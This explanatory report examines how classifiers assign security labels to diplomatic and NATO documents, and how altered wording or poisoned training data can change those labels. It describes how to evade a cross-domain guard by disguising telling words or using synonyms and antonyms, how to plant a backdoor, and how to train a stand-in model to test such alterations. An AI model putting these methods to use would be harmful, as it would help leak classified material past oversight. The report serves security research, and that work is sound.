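The studies used different documents and different numbers of labels, and some of the highest scores may have come from text that contained the answer. The rise from 80% in 2010 to 96% in 2026 therefore may not reflect steady improvement.

### Markings left in the text

A US cable often has a code such as (C) or (S) at the start of each paragraph. Its text may also state that the cable is classified, or repeat a notice about who may receive it. A model can exploit these cues just as it can exploit the stamps on scanned pages.

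Zainab and colleagues measured how much classification markings left in the text can raise a classifier's score. A simple word-counting model scored 99.0% on raw cables, and the same kind of model scored 86.26% on the cleaned collection, which had the markings removed. If the two sets were comparable, the markings had hidden more than nine-tenths of the errors. The paper doesn't establish that the sets contained the same cables, so some of the 13-point drop could have another cause. The researchers also found no explicit account of marking removal in earlier studies of the leaked cables, which makes those studies' scores hard to interpret.

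It is difficult to remove every trace of a marking from a document. Before cleaning their cables, Sariçiçek and Dener used LIME, a technique that removes words from a document and records how the prediction changes. In one cable, a single letter left over from a paragraph code influenced the prediction more than any word about the subject. They then replaced such codes with a neutral placeholder, but the placeholder still affected some predictions, presumably because its position showed that a marking had been there. In the FRUS records, the word "declassified", which often comes from archive notes added later, made a prediction of SECRET more likely.

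The problem arises when the model is used on new drafts, because an unlabelled draft has no paragraph codes. If a model has learned that documents without codes are usually unclassified, it will tend to give new secrets too low a label. None of these studies tested this, but it follows fairly directly from how such a model learns.

### Old subjects, old rules and poor scans

Once the markings are removed, a classifier has to rely on subject matter, which dates quickly. In the Gazi study, the words behind TOP SECRET predictions included "Brezhnev", the Soviet leader who died in 1982. "Qaeda" and "Hariri" (the Lebanese prime minister assassinated in 2005) pointed to SECRET in the cables, and "Zaire" did so in FRUS. These are sensible clues for sorting old files, but they are of little use for a report on a drone programme that began last year, and they could lead a model to over-classify a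 school history of the Cold War.

Researchers usually test a classifier by splitting a collection at random, which puts cables about the same crisis in both the training set and the test set. A model can then do well by recognising the crisis, so the test hides this weakness. Brown and Charlebois deliberately set a harder test, using documents whose subjects and periods differed from those in the training set. They found their system highly sensitive to a document's topic and to changes in security policy.

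The State Department has faced a version of this problem. According to the American Historical Association, the department's staff use machine learning to help review old diplomatic cables for declassification, after a pilot whose test results came in January 2023. Those running the program recognised from the start that the cables of 1998 and the security concerns of 2023 differed from what the model had been trained to judge.

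Classification rules change over time, as do the subjects of documents. LIMITED OFFICIAL USE, an old State Department marking, is not a classification level under the current executive order. Zainab and colleagues counted it as sensitive. Sariçiçek and Dener left cables with this marking out of their main test, and when they counted them as UNCLASSIFIED, accuracy rose from 95.23% to 97.34%. Their headline figure of 96.12% comes from a slightly different calculation. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest giving models the official classification guides, which would at least let an office update the rules without waiting for thousands of new examples.

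The evidence on whether poor scans make classification worse is mixed. Gelbard and Hamilton list scanning errors among the difficulties of their documents, and Bass and colleagues' damaged missile name is an example of such an error. But Richter and Wrona found that this noise did not make classification of NATO documents less effective. These findings may be compatible, since a method that counts thousands of ordinary words can tolerate many misspellings unless a document's label depends on one rare name. Documents written on a computer have no scanning errors, so live use could be easier than the tests in this respect.

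Reading only the start of a document is a more serious limitation. The Gazi model took in at most 256 tokens, which is less than a page. Doubling the limit to 512 reduced accuracy on both collections. The researchers attribute the drop to the padding added to short cables to fill the longer input. Alternatively, the model may have classified documents by the kind of opening they had rather than by the damaging passage.

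### Labels that were wrong in the first place

All these scores measure agreement with the person who originally labelled the document. Audits have often found the assigned level wrong or doubtful, so Zainab and colleagues are too generous when they call such labels uniquely reliable because trained officials assigned them. Gelbard and Hamilton name uncertain human labels as a limit on their results. Souza and colleagues called for research on how consistently officials agree about what is classified.

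Wrong labels from officials distort both the number and the direction of a classifier's measured errors. If officials set one label in ten a level too high and the rest correctly, a perfect classifier tested against those labels would score 90%, and all its apparent errors would count as under-classification. A classifier that had learned to repeat the officials' mistakes would score 100%. So the Gazi model may have labelled some of the 26 "under-classified" cables correctly and others too low. Only a fresh review by someone who knows the subject could determine which.

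The FRUS collection also has uncertain labels. Of the 2,124 records that the researchers treated as UNCLASSIFIED, only 192 had that marking, and the other 1,932 had none. Sariçiçek and Dener argue that an unmarked document is in effect unclassified, because the executive order recognises only three classified levels. But a note from the 1960s may lack a marking only because nobody stamped it. Some of the 21 test records that the model placed above UNCLASSIFIED might therefore have needed protection, and the four it labelled TOP SECRET would be good ones to check first.

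This also makes it hard to compare classifiers with people. Auditors check human labels against the markings inside the document or their own judgement, while researchers check machine labels against the human ones. A 12% error rate for each would therefore measure different things. A fair comparison would need the same expert panel to judge both.

### Would a larger language model do better?

Sariçiçek and Dener also trained three general-purpose language models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The best of these scored 64.48% on the cables. Sariçiçek and Dener conclude that models built to generate text are structurally unsuited to choosing among fixed security labels.

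The results are too weak to support that conclusion. Labelling every test cable UNCLASSIFIED would score 58.9%, and only one of the reported configurations beat that. On FRUS, labelling everything SECRET would score 54.5%, and no configuration did better. When a trained model scores below a constant answer, the training is the first thing to suspect. The researchers had compressed the models to save memory and trained only small added components. They tried larger components and lighter compression, but did not report training a full model. Their survey also describes a 2024 study in which Han and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on leaked cables and reported 98% to 99% accuracy. That figure may be unreliable, for example because markings were left in the text, but it hardly suggests a structural barrier.

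None of this evidence covers frontier models, the most capable systems from the large AI companies, and there seems to be no public test of one on official security levels. The nearest comparisons concern other kinds of sensitive text. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) tested whether models could find sentences that the US government may withhold because they reveal internal deliberations. A model with 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer, did nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is a cheap commercial model rather than a leading one. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) found that specialised training helped a model with 27 billion parameters sort documents into categories such as credentials and medical data, but these categories don't indicate what security level a military document needs.

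Both studies favour local models because sending uncleared documents to an outside company is itself a disclosure risk. An agency might avoid frontier models for that reason, but researchers could still test one on declassified papers, which anyone may send to a commercial service. Interpreting the score would be harder, because the leaked cables and the FRUS volumes have been on the public internet for years with their labels, and a frontier model may well have seen them during training. A convincing test would need documents that were declassified after the model's training ended.

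## How can altering a document change its predicted label?

A classifier predicts a document's label from the words it recognises. Because people read for meaning, someone who changes which words the classifier recognises but keeps the meaning can change the label without a reader noticing anything wrong. Researchers call a document altered this way an adversarial example.

A classifier learns from its training documents which words to treat as evidence for a label. Souza and colleagues found that State Department cables from the 1970s were more likely to be classified if they were about international negotiations, military operations or high-level communications. A model trained on these cables will probably give weight to words associated with those subjects, even in a document that uses them harmlessly.

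### A worked example

Take an invented classifier with two labels, "classified" and "unclassified". Every document starts with a score of −1, because most of the training documents were unclassified. Each of four telling words, "ambush", "garrison", "jamming" and "howitzer", adds 1. When there are only two labels, the softmax reduces to

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}$$

where $s$ is the score and $p$ is the probability of "classified".

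| Telling words recognised | Score | Probability of "classified" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% | unclassified |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | tie |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | classified |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | classified |
| 4 | 3 | 95% | classified |

The sentence "The ambush near the garrison will open with jamming and howitzer fire" contains all four words, so it scores 3. If someone alters those words so that a soldier can still recognise them but the model can't, the score falls to −1 and the label becomes "unclassified", although the sentence still reveals the ambush.

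By the same arithmetic, adding words can raise a document's probability of being classified. A notice about a museum's open day contains none of the four words and has a probability of 27%. If someone adds a line about the old howitzer that once guarded the garrison, the probability rises to 73%, and a guard that relies on the label will block the notice.

In this example, raising a label is easier than lowering one. Adding two words gets the notice blocked, while the ambush report keeps its label after two alterations and reaches only a tie after three. Lowering the label would be harder still for a report that mentioned the howitzers on every page, at least if the model counts each mention. It would be much easier for a short document with only one or two telling words.

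The prediction also depends on the starting score. If most of the training documents had been classified and the score had started at +1, the ambush report would still have a 73% probability of being classified after losing all four words. When a document contains few words the model has learned, the model tends to predict whichever label was common in the training data. Heavy garbling should therefore push documents towards UNCLASSIFIED in a model trained on the leaked cables, and towards SECRET in one trained on the FRUS records.

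That prediction is only rough. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) point out in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that a model's score is poorly constrained for inputs unlike anything in its training data. A badly garbled document is such an input, so an attacker can't be sure which way its label will move.

Attackers had worked out both tricks, hiding evidence and adding it, long before anyone tried them on security labels. As Biggio and colleagues describe, spammers disguise words that filters associate with spam, and they insert words common in legitimate email. The second trick matters when the defender sets a strict limit. If a guard released only documents with less than a 10% probability of being classified, hiding all four telling words would not be enough, because the ambush report would stay at 27%. Adding two words that each counted −1 would bring it down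 to about 5%. (The same strict guard would also stop every ordinary document that lacked such reassuring words.)

In modern language models, the weight of "howitzer" isn't fixed but depends on the words around it, so one alteration can have a larger or smaller effect than a simple sum would suggest. Larger models are not necessarily harder to fool. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* compared models on four tasks, such as detecting propaganda and rumours, while altering individual characters and words. It found that attacks on Gemma, a family of open models from Google, were up to 27% more successful than attacks on the older and smaller BERT. The tasks did not involve security labels, and Gemma is far from the most capable kind of model available in 2026, so the result is only a warning against assuming that larger models are safer.

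### Altered characters, synonyms and antonyms

The researchers who attacked the NATO classifier used three kinds of change.

Readers usually recognise a word with altered characters, but software that splits text into tokens may break it into fragments that rarely appeared in the model's training data. The damage to "TOW" in the scanned missile document had this effect by accident. A deliberate change can be much harder to see. *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* by Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) gives the example of a spam message in which the word "Sale" is altered so that it looks the same to a reader but no longer triggers the filter.

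Someone can replace a telling word with a correctly spelled synonym, such as "howitzer" with "gun". The sentence still looks normal, so neither a spelling checker nor a hurried reader has a reason to flag it. *A Visual Analytics Framework for Adversarial Text Generation* (2019) notes that swapping words with equivalent meanings can change the score, though ideally only a change in meaning would. Military synonyms are also less interchangeable than they look. "Destroy" and "neutralise" are close in everyday English, but an artillery officer would treat them as different orders.

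Replacing a word with its antonym reverses the meaning, which makes the result hard to interpret. Suppose a press summary contains the sentence "The alliance has publicly confirmed the deployment", and someone changes "publicly" to "privately". The original sentence was harmless, but the new one may reveal something the alliance has kept secret. If the classifier now raises the label, it may well be right, but a researcher who still treated the old label as correct would count the change as a successful attack.

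Other antonyms don't change the correct label. "The brigade will advance at dawn" and "The brigade will retreat at dawn" would both need protection if they described a real plan. No rule can determine whether an antonym has changed the correct label, so a person who knows the subject has to read and relabel the altered document. Without that step, a test that uses antonyms can't separate the classifier's errors from reasonable responses to a different text.

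The difficulty goes back to how researchers define an attack. Biggio and colleagues describe the attacker's aim as a search for the altered version $x$ of an original $x_0$ that has the lowest score $g$, within a limit on how far it may differ:

$$\min_x g(x) \quad \text{such that} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max}$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between the two versions. For a spam message, this might be the number of changed words, kept small so that the advertisement still makes sense. But the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) observes that one added word can crucially change the facts of a news article. Similarly, inserting "not" into a military order can reverse its meaning.

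Replacing words with antonyms is also a bad way to steal information, because a recipient who didn't know which words to reverse would think, for example, that a brigade was retreating when it was about to advance. The method would be more useful for sabotage. A false report with the right label could mislead everyone entitled to read it, and a more accurate classifier would not prevent that.

Documents also change for innocent reasons. Kyrre Wahl Kongsgård's group at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) noted in *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments* (Kongsgård, Nordbotten et al., 2016) that staff summarise and rewrite sensitive documents or paste paragraphs from them into new ones, and that researchers had done little to test classifiers on the results. An officer who shortens a report for a general may replace half the words that indicate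 its sensitivity without thinking about the classifier.

### Corrupted training data

In the attacks described so far, the attacker changes a document after the model's training is finished. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls this evasion and distinguishes it from poisoning, in which an attacker interferes with the training. A poisoner might control some of the training documents, their labels, the model's weights or the training code.

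In the worked example, an attacker could add many harmless documents about howitzers to the training collection, all correctly marked unclassified. The model might then learn that "howitzer" adds 0 instead of 1. If the attacker did the same for the other three words, the ambush report would score −1 with its text unchanged, and even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the report because the fault would be in the model.

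Poisoning a model can make it mislabel every document that uses the affected words, whereas altering a document changes only that document's label. In a more selective form, which NIST lists as backdoor poisoning, the model mislabels only documents that contain a particular word or pattern. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this because the model labels other documents normally.

Poisoning usually requires different access. Documents that staff mark every day are an obvious source of training data, so anyone authorised to mark them could influence a later version of the model. NIST also warns about suppliers. An agency that starts from a model built elsewhere, as most developers of security classifiers do, depends on everyone who handled it beforehand.

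Staff who choose the higher security level when in doubt also distort what the model learns, but a saboteur can choose which subjects the model mislabels.

### Letting a secret pass or blocking a harmless document

Attacks on a classifier can also be divided by the damage they do. Sethi and Kantardzic describe a scheme in which an integrity attack increases false negatives, so the system accepts material it should have stopped. An availability attack causes so many errors that legitimate users can no longer rely on the service.

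An integrity attack on a cross-domain guard gets a secret document through as unclassified, and an availability attack gets harmless documents blocked. In the worked example, hiding the four telling words in the ambush report is an integrity attack. Adding two of those words to the museum notice is a small availability attack, and adding the same two to a template that a whole headquarters uses would be a large one.

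Other authorities define these terms differently. NIST's Apostol Vassilev defines an integrity violation as causing incorrect model output, and an availability breakdown as disrupting timely and reliable access to the model. Under those definitions, a label pushed too high is also an integrity violation, because the model still runs but its wrong output makes the document unavailable. The right term also depends on whether it describes the model or the information, since an attack on the classifier's integrity can result in a loss of confidentiality for the secret.

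### Who could do this?

The access an attacker needs varies a great deal:

| Attacker | Access needed | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| Author or editor | Permission to change the document | Either error |
| Malicious software on a restricted network | Control of a computer or account there | Mainly a lower label, to get information out |
| Outsider who plants wording in a source or template | None to the network, but somebody inside must reuse the text | Either error, with little control over which documents |
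| Person who supplies or labels training documents | Influence over the training collection | Either error, across many documents |
| Supplier of the model | Control before the agency installs it | Either error, possibly triggered by chosen wording |

An attacker also needs to know which words affect the label. Biggio and colleagues tested attacks on software that detects malicious PDF files. In one case, the attacker knew everything about the model. In the other, she knew only its general type and how it represented files, so she trained a substitute model on similar data. The researchers concluded that attackers could easily evade such systems.

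Sethi and Kantardzic assumed the attacker knew even less. Their simulated attacker learned from whether the system accepted or rejected her submissions, and this was enough to evade classifiers on ten datasets and a commercial Google prediction service.

A military guard would be harder to study with test messages. A spammer can send thousands of them from disposable accounts, but an officer who has 40 transfers blocked in a week will probably have to explain them. She would do better to train a stand-in model on declassified cables, which are public, and test her alterations on that, because alterations that fool one model often fool another. The stand-in would be least reliable for documents about current weapons programmes whose vocabulary appears in no public archive, and those documents are likely to contain the most valuable secrets.

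### Doesn't an insider have easier ways to leak?

Someone who can edit a secret document can leak it without knowing any machine learning. *Automated U.S Diplomatic Cables Security Classification* (Alzhrani, Rudd and colleagues, 2017) mentions leaks through email, printers and any other untrusted channel. An insider could also photograph a screen or memorise a date. Chelsea Manning, for example, did not have to fool a classifier to leak the US diplomatic cables, which were the largest collection of sensitive documents WikiLeaks had distributed up to then, according to *Automated Big Text Security Classification* (2016).

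A dishonest user can get a file past many guards without altering it. According to a notice from the University of Oslo (2017) about Kongsgård's doctoral thesis, users of existing systems must label each file themselves before a transfer, which assumes that they are honest and always right. A dishonest user can just choose "Unclassified", and has a reason to disguise the text only if something also checks the contents.

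Guards often check documents' security labels. In *Data Leakage Prevention for Secure Cross-Domain Information Exchange*, Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues (2017) describe guards that search for mislabelled documents using lists of forbidden words. They propose models that learn from examples which words to look for, but warn that naive versions of these models are vulnerable to manipulation.

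The best reply to the insider objection is that an automated release gate can make a leak look authorised. An insider whose file passed the guard with an approved label can blame the classifier if anyone asks, whereas a photograph of a screen has no innocent explanation. Cryptography doesn't solve this, because it can only establish that a label is authentic. FFI's *Information sharing across security domains* describes making sure the label was correct to begin with as a more fundamental problem. A valid signature on a wrong label would make the transfer look more trustworthy than it was.

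The objection holds for someone who wants to reveal one fact once, and memorising it or photographing it with a phone is easier. The gate is more attractive to an insider who plans to send documents through it every week for years. It is more attractive still to malicious software on an isolated network, which can't remove printed pages and may have no other way to send data out.

Tampering can still be discovered, because the altered text stays in the file. An investigator who finds "howitzer" spelled with a letter from another alphabet will suspect tampering, but a synonym is easy to pass off as a matter of style.

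Insiders who want a higher label can more simply mark the document SECRET themselves, but the decision is then in their own names.

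## Which way did labels move when NATO documents were altered?

Labels moved in both directions when Pizzimenti, Oberti, Wrona and Calzarossa altered declassified NATO papers. Most classified papers dropped to a lower label, often NATO UNCLASSIFIED, while unclassified papers rose into the classified levels. This seems to be the only published attack on a classifier that predicts official security labels. The work dates back to the University of Pavia in the 2019–2020 academic year, soon after BERT's release, so it is an early result about a model that is now old.

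### The archive and the classifier

The collection held 21,643 documents from the Cold War. Nearly 8,900 (about 41%) had the lowest label, NATO UNCLASSIFIED, and only 325 (1.5%) had the highest, COSMIC TOP SECRET, a ratio of about 27 to 1. Software read the text from scanned pages, and the correct labels came from the stamps on those pages.

BERT labelled 87.2% of documents correctly before they were altered, compared with 41% for a program that always answers UNCLASSIFIED. Since BERT was already getting about one label in eight wrong, some altered documents with a wrong label would have had one anyway. An attack's effect shows only in documents that the model originally labelled correctly.

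The scanning software may have turned some of the stamps into readable text, which would be a weakness in the data. The most influential word in a document could then be "SECRET" itself, and damaging it would make the classifier look more fragile than it would be on an unstamped draft. The accuracy of 87.2% suggests that this was not widespread, since it is close to what Zainab and colleagues got from a simple model on cables without markings, and far below that model's near-perfect score with the markings left in. This is weak evidence, though, because scanning software often garbles stamps, and a minority of readable ones could have survived without raising the overall score much.

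### Three kinds of change, at two strengths

The researchers changed either 10% or 40% of a document's words, which is 30 or 120 words on a 300-word page. They altered characters within the words or replaced the words with either synonyms or antonyms.

They also chose the words either at random or by how much each word influenced the model's prediction. Random character changes roughly simulate accidents such as a bad scan. Choosing by influence simulates an attacker who has the model, or a good copy of it, and can find the words that matter. A classifier might perform well under random changes but badly under targeted ones, because most words in a staff paper contribute little to its label and random changes mostly fall on those words.

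### Where the labels went

The table gives the main movements. Any change to an UNCLASSIFIED document's label is necessarily upward.

| Alteration | Correct label | What happened to the prediction | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | Classified levels | Mostly fell to UNCLASSIFIED | Under-classification |
| Characters, influential words, 10% | RESTRICTED | No document kept its correct label | Either direction possible |
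| Characters, influential words, 10% | UNCLASSIFIED | No document kept its correct label | Over-classification |
| Synonyms | Classified levels | Often fell, but stopped above UNCLASSIFIED | Under-classification |
| Antonyms | Classified levels | Mostly fell to UNCLASSIFIED | Under-classification |
| Antonyms, random words | UNCLASSIFIED | Rose, for example to RESTRICTED | Over-classification |

The strongest result came from altering characters in influential words. With only 10% of the words altered, no RESTRICTED or UNCLASSIFIED document kept its correct label. A program that ignored the text and always answered UNCLASSIFIED would have labelled every UNCLASSIFIED document correctly, so the alterations must have misled the model as well as depriving it of information.

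If every document in a queue were altered in this way, a cross-domain guard that released only what the model labelled UNCLASSIFIED would, on these results, release most of the secret documents and block all the unclassified ones. The researchers described these outcomes as a data breach and a denial of service. "Data breach" is slightly too strong, because a secret document labelled NATO UNCLASSIFIED has not yet reached the public, but it has lost the clearance requirement that kept most people from seeing it.

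The synonym changes would not cause a leak through the same guard, because it would still block a SECRET report whose label dropped to CONFIDENTIAL or RESTRICTED. But a guard between a SECRET network and a RESTRICTED one would release that report if its label fell two levels. Inside a single headquarters, even a drop of one level lets people read the report when their clearance is too low. A test that counts only secrets labelled UNCLASSIFIED would therefore miss much of the harm that synonyms can do.

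In this experiment, synonyms were the hardest change to notice but had the milder effect on secret documents. This is somewhat reassuring for defenders, although synonyms could still be enough for an attacker who only needs to lower a document's label by one level.

### Does damaged text fall back to the commonest label?

Labels may have moved downward because the model tends to assign a common training label when a document has little in common with its training data, and UNCLASSIFIED was the most common label in this archive. This explanation is an inference from the published pattern, and nobody has tested it on the NATO classifier.

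The explanation fits several results. Character changes leave fewer words that the model can recognise, and they moved most classified documents to UNCLASSIFIED. The model can still recognise synonyms, which usually come from the same field, so they should weaken the evidence without removing it. Neighbouring levels share most of their vocabulary, so a small loss of evidence could easily move a document from SECRET to CONFIDENTIAL while leaving it well above UNCLASSIFIED.

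But in the strongest test, none of the damaged UNCLASSIFIED documents kept their label. The same explanation predicts that they would, because UNCLASSIFIED is the label the model is supposed to fall back to.

A different fallback label doesn't explain the results either. If damaged text always moved towards RESTRICTED, the RESTRICTED documents would have kept their label, but none did. If it moved towards CONFIDENTIAL or anything higher, the classified documents would not have mostly ended up as UNCLASSIFIED.

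The way the researchers picked the words probably accounts for much of the remainder. Removing words at random weakens the evidence for every label. Removing the most influential words mainly weakens the evidence for the label that the model currently prefers, and leaves the evidence for its rivals standing. Take an invented administrative notice with these scores before and after someone garbles two words, each of which had added 0.4 to the score for UNCLASSIFIED:

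| Label | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNCLASSIFIED | 2.0 | 57% | 1.2 | 38% |
| RESTRICTED | 1.5 | 35% | 1.5 | 51% |
| CONFIDENTIAL | 0 | 8% | 0 | 11% |

The classifier labels the notice RESTRICTED because the evidence for UNCLASSIFIED has weakened, although the notice contains nothing new that suggests sensitivity. The same process would move a SECRET paper off SECRET, often to UNCLASSIFIED, which the mix of training documents favoured from the start. On this account, the fallback to UNCLASSIFIED is real, but it only affects documents whose own label no longer scores highest. An UNCLASSIFIED document in that position can only move to a higher label.

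Replacing words with antonyms also made the model label most classified documents UNCLASSIFIED, as garbled characters did, even though antonyms are ordinary, correctly spelled words that the model should recognise. Antonyms also raised the labels of unclassified documents when the words to replace were chosen at random, so targeting particular words can't have caused that effect.

A better guess is that antonyms reverse the evidence. Replacing "enemy", "war" and "military" with "friend", "peace" and "civilian" makes a paper look much less like a war plan. The reverse substitution turns a press notice about civilian aid in peacetime into one about military aid in wartime. In the simple scoring model, where words are worth +1 or −1, garbling a scored word moves the score by one point, while replacing it with a word of the opposite sign moves it by two. This would explain why antonyms were so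 effective and why they worked in both directions.

One weakness of this guess is that many opposites appear in the same contexts ("the brigade will advance", "the brigade will retreat"), so a model trained to predict missing words may treat them as nearly interchangeable. Many military nouns, such as "howitzer", also have no antonym. Some of the upward moves may have been reasonable because the meaning of the text had changed.

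Three fairly easy tests would help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could give the model blank or meaningless text to see directly which label it falls back on. They could record each document's second most probable label before altering it, then check whether targeted changes move the document to that label. They could also retrain the model on equal numbers of documents at each level. If the fallback matters, garbled secret documents should then scatter across the levels, while the antonym versions should still move to lower levels because their evidence is reversed.

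If the fallback is real, accidental damage would mainly cause over-restriction in an office whose files are mostly SECRET. The finding that damage mostly lowers labels may therefore apply only to this archive and others like it, while the finding that targeted edits can change almost any label seems more general.

### How much weight can the numbers bear?

The experiment gives little evidence about the papers whose exposure would do the most damage, because the test set contained only 17 COSMIC TOP SECRET papers. Each one is nearly 6% of that group. If nine of the 17 had changed label, the true share of such papers that change could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 74%. Even if all 17 had changed, it could be as low as about 80%.

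For the other labels the difficulty is different. The researchers don't state how many documents they attacked at each level, and the force of "none kept its label" depends entirely on that number. If a share $s$ of all such documents would really survive the attack, the probability of seeing no survivors among $n$ documents is

$$(1 - s)^n$$

Setting this to 5% gives the largest survival rate that zero survivors can't comfortably rule out:

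| Documents attacked | Survival rate still compatible with no survivors |
|---|---|
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 20 | up to 14% |
| 100 | up to 3% |

The 17 COSMIC TOP SECRET papers are about 5% of the 325 with that label in the archive. If the researchers held back the same proportion of UNCLASSIFIED documents and attacked them all, there would have been more than 400, and the fact that none kept its label would be close to conclusive. If they attacked only a handful, the result would be a striking example but weak evidence. The larger number seems likelier because the label is so common, but this is an assumption.

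Nobody tested whether readers would notice the changes. Thirty altered words on a 300-word page is roughly one per line. A reader might blame the scanning software for this in a scanned Cold War text, but it would look very strange in a report that a colleague typed yesterday. At 40%, or 120 altered words on the page, a misspelled version would hardly pass as an ordinary document. The 40% results are therefore better evidence of how the model fails than of what an attacker could do without being noticed.

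However, 10% is only the smaller of the two amounts the researchers tried. When they targeted influential words, no RESTRICTED or UNCLASSIFIED document kept its label at 10%, so a smaller amount may be enough, perhaps much smaller for a document already close to the boundary between two labels. An experiment that looked for the fewest changes needed to alter each document's label would be more useful to a defender than one with fixed percentages.

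The percentage of words altered can also be misleading for long documents. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at once, or fewer than 400 words of typical English. If a developer feeds in only the opening of a 4,000-word report, a tenth of the model's input is fewer than 40 words, about 1% of the report. In *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed leaked US cables and found that the sensitive material tended to cluster near the beginning and the end. They describe this as a qualitative observation and didn't measure it. If NATO papers follow the same pattern, an attacker could alter only the beginning and end of a report.

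The age of the archive also matters. The influential words in a Cold War collection are probably the names, places and weapons of that period, and a modern report would contain few of them. With fewer familiar words to support it, a modern report's label could be easier to change than the labels in the experiment. But a modern report would also have clean text instead of scanned text, which gives the model more usable words before any attack. The experiment can't show which effect is larger.

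### Has anyone repeated it?

No replication on security labels seems to have appeared by October 2026, with BERT or any newer model, partly because material is scarce. About four years after the NATO work began, Bass and colleagues pointed out that research in this field is hard to reproduce because the sensitivity of classified information restricts access to documents, and existing sources often lack open tools for collecting them and checking their quality.

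The closest evidence comes from attacks on other kinds of text classifier. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) altered individual words in texts that models had to check for misinformation. Their attack succeeded more than 99% of the time. The models included BERT and a version of RoBERTa, a similar model, that had already been trained on altered examples. The method could also skip or delete words to find the smallest change that altered a prediction. The NATO experiment did not include this kind of search.

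This makes the complete failure on RESTRICTED and UNCLASSIFIED documents easier to believe, because a success rate near 100% against BERT is evidently not limited to old NATO scans. It doesn't show which way security labels move, though. A text in these tasks is labelled either as misinformation or not, so a successful attack can only switch one label to the other, with no equivalent of a SECRET document being relabelled RESTRICTED instead of UNCLASSIFIED.

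The gap between the effects of synonyms and garbled characters in the NATO results also has some independent support. In *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024) ran three types of attack against five language models that had to judge whether a text was positive or negative. Changing whole words had very different effects from changing characters. The size of the gap probably wouldn't carry over, though, because film reviews are so different from war plans.

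Newer models might do better or worse. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, the misinformation benchmark, found Gemma easier to fool than BERT. It took account of how similar each replacement was to the original text, so its result doesn't depend on heavily altering the document. None of these experiments tested a frontier system on a security document. A much more capable model might read misspellings as easily as a person does and still be fooled by synonyms or reversed words, but this is a guess that would be fairly easy to check.

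Meanwhile, work on security labels has concentrated on reducing ordinary errors. The 2026 system from Zainab and colleagues combines BERT and RoBERTa to process the opening and end of each cable, then compares the result with that of a separate model that covers the whole text. A small language model resolves disagreements. The full system found 93.54% of the sensitive cables, compared with 86.66% for BERT alone. On the 8,387 sensitive cables in their collection, this would cut the number missed from about 1,120 to about 540.

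Such a design could make targeted alterations harder, since someone who disguised the opening of a cable would still have to deal with its end and with the whole-text model. But it relies on the two model families that Fazla and colleagues defeated almost every time. The published evaluation includes trials with parts of the system removed, significance tests and explanations of individual predictions, but no tests on deliberately altered cables. Halving the ordinary misses is a real gain, but the number of secrets that deliberate alteration would let through remains unknown.

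Researchers could reasonably repeat the NATO experiment on the declassified US papers that Bass and colleagues collected. These papers cover several classification levels, so researchers could record how far each label moved as well as whether it moved. Gelbard and Hamilton have already trained a newer model than BERT on them. The current US system has no RESTRICTED level, so papers from recent decades could not repeat the test on one of the two labels that failed completely. A different mix of labels would help show whether altered documents still move to UNCLASSIFIED when that is no longer the safest guess.

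## How should the two errors be weighed against each other?

Classifiers usually output the most probable label, which is the best choice only if every error does equal harm. An office that fears disclosure more than delay can keep the same model and change the rule that turns its probabilities into labels. To do so, it has to put a number on the harm from each error. It can measure harm in money or in something else, such as wasted time (Elkan, 2001, *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*), but it must use the same unit for every error.

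### The limit for releasing a document

Suppose a cross-domain guard either releases a document as unclassified or holds it back. Let $p$ be the probability that the document is classified, $C_{under}$ the loss from releasing a classified document, and $C_{over}$ the loss from holding back an unclassified one. For now, assume that correct decisions cause no loss.

Releasing the document does harm only if it is classified, so the expected cost is $p \, C_{under}$. Holding it does harm only if it is unclassified, so the expected cost is $(1-p) \, C_{over}$. Releasing is cheaper when $p \, C_{under} < (1-p) \, C_{over}$, which rearranges to

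$$p < \frac{C_{over}}{C_{over} + C_{under}}$$

If disclosure and over-restriction are equally bad, the guard holds back a document when the probability that it is sensitive exceeds 50%, which amounts to picking the more probable label. If disclosure is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%, and the guard holds back a document that has a 98% chance of being harmless.

Any probability limit for releasing documents implies a relative weight for the two errors, even if nobody chose that weight deliberately. A guard that releases only documents with less than a 10% probability of being classified gives one disclosure the same weight as nine needless blocks.

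Correct decisions can have costs too. If every held document takes staff time worth as much as one over-restriction, holding costs $(1-p) + 1$, and the limit doubles from 1% to 2%. Such costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan criticises a published cost table for bank loans in which refusing a good customer cost 1 and refusing a bad one cost nothing. Refusing leaves the bank with the same cash in both cases, so the two entries should have been equal.

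A 1% limit fits badly with the US executive order, which tells officials to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need to classify it. A guard doesn't directly conflict with the order, because it can hold a document temporarily without classifying it. A tool that suggests labels to writers would conflict with the order, because at that limit it would recommend classifying many documents that are probably harmless.

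### Ten thousand documents

The next example uses invented figures for one classifier at two settings. The batch has 10,000 documents, of which 1,000 are classified.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Classified documents released | 50 | 10 |
| Unclassified documents held back | 900 | 3,600 |

Setting B prevents 40 disclosures at the price of 2,700 extra over-restrictions, or 67.5 for each disclosure prevented. It is therefore better only if one disclosure costs more than 67.5 over-restrictions. The office could also ignore the classifier and either release everything or block everything, which gives four policies to compare:

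| Cost of one disclosure, counted in over-restrictions | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
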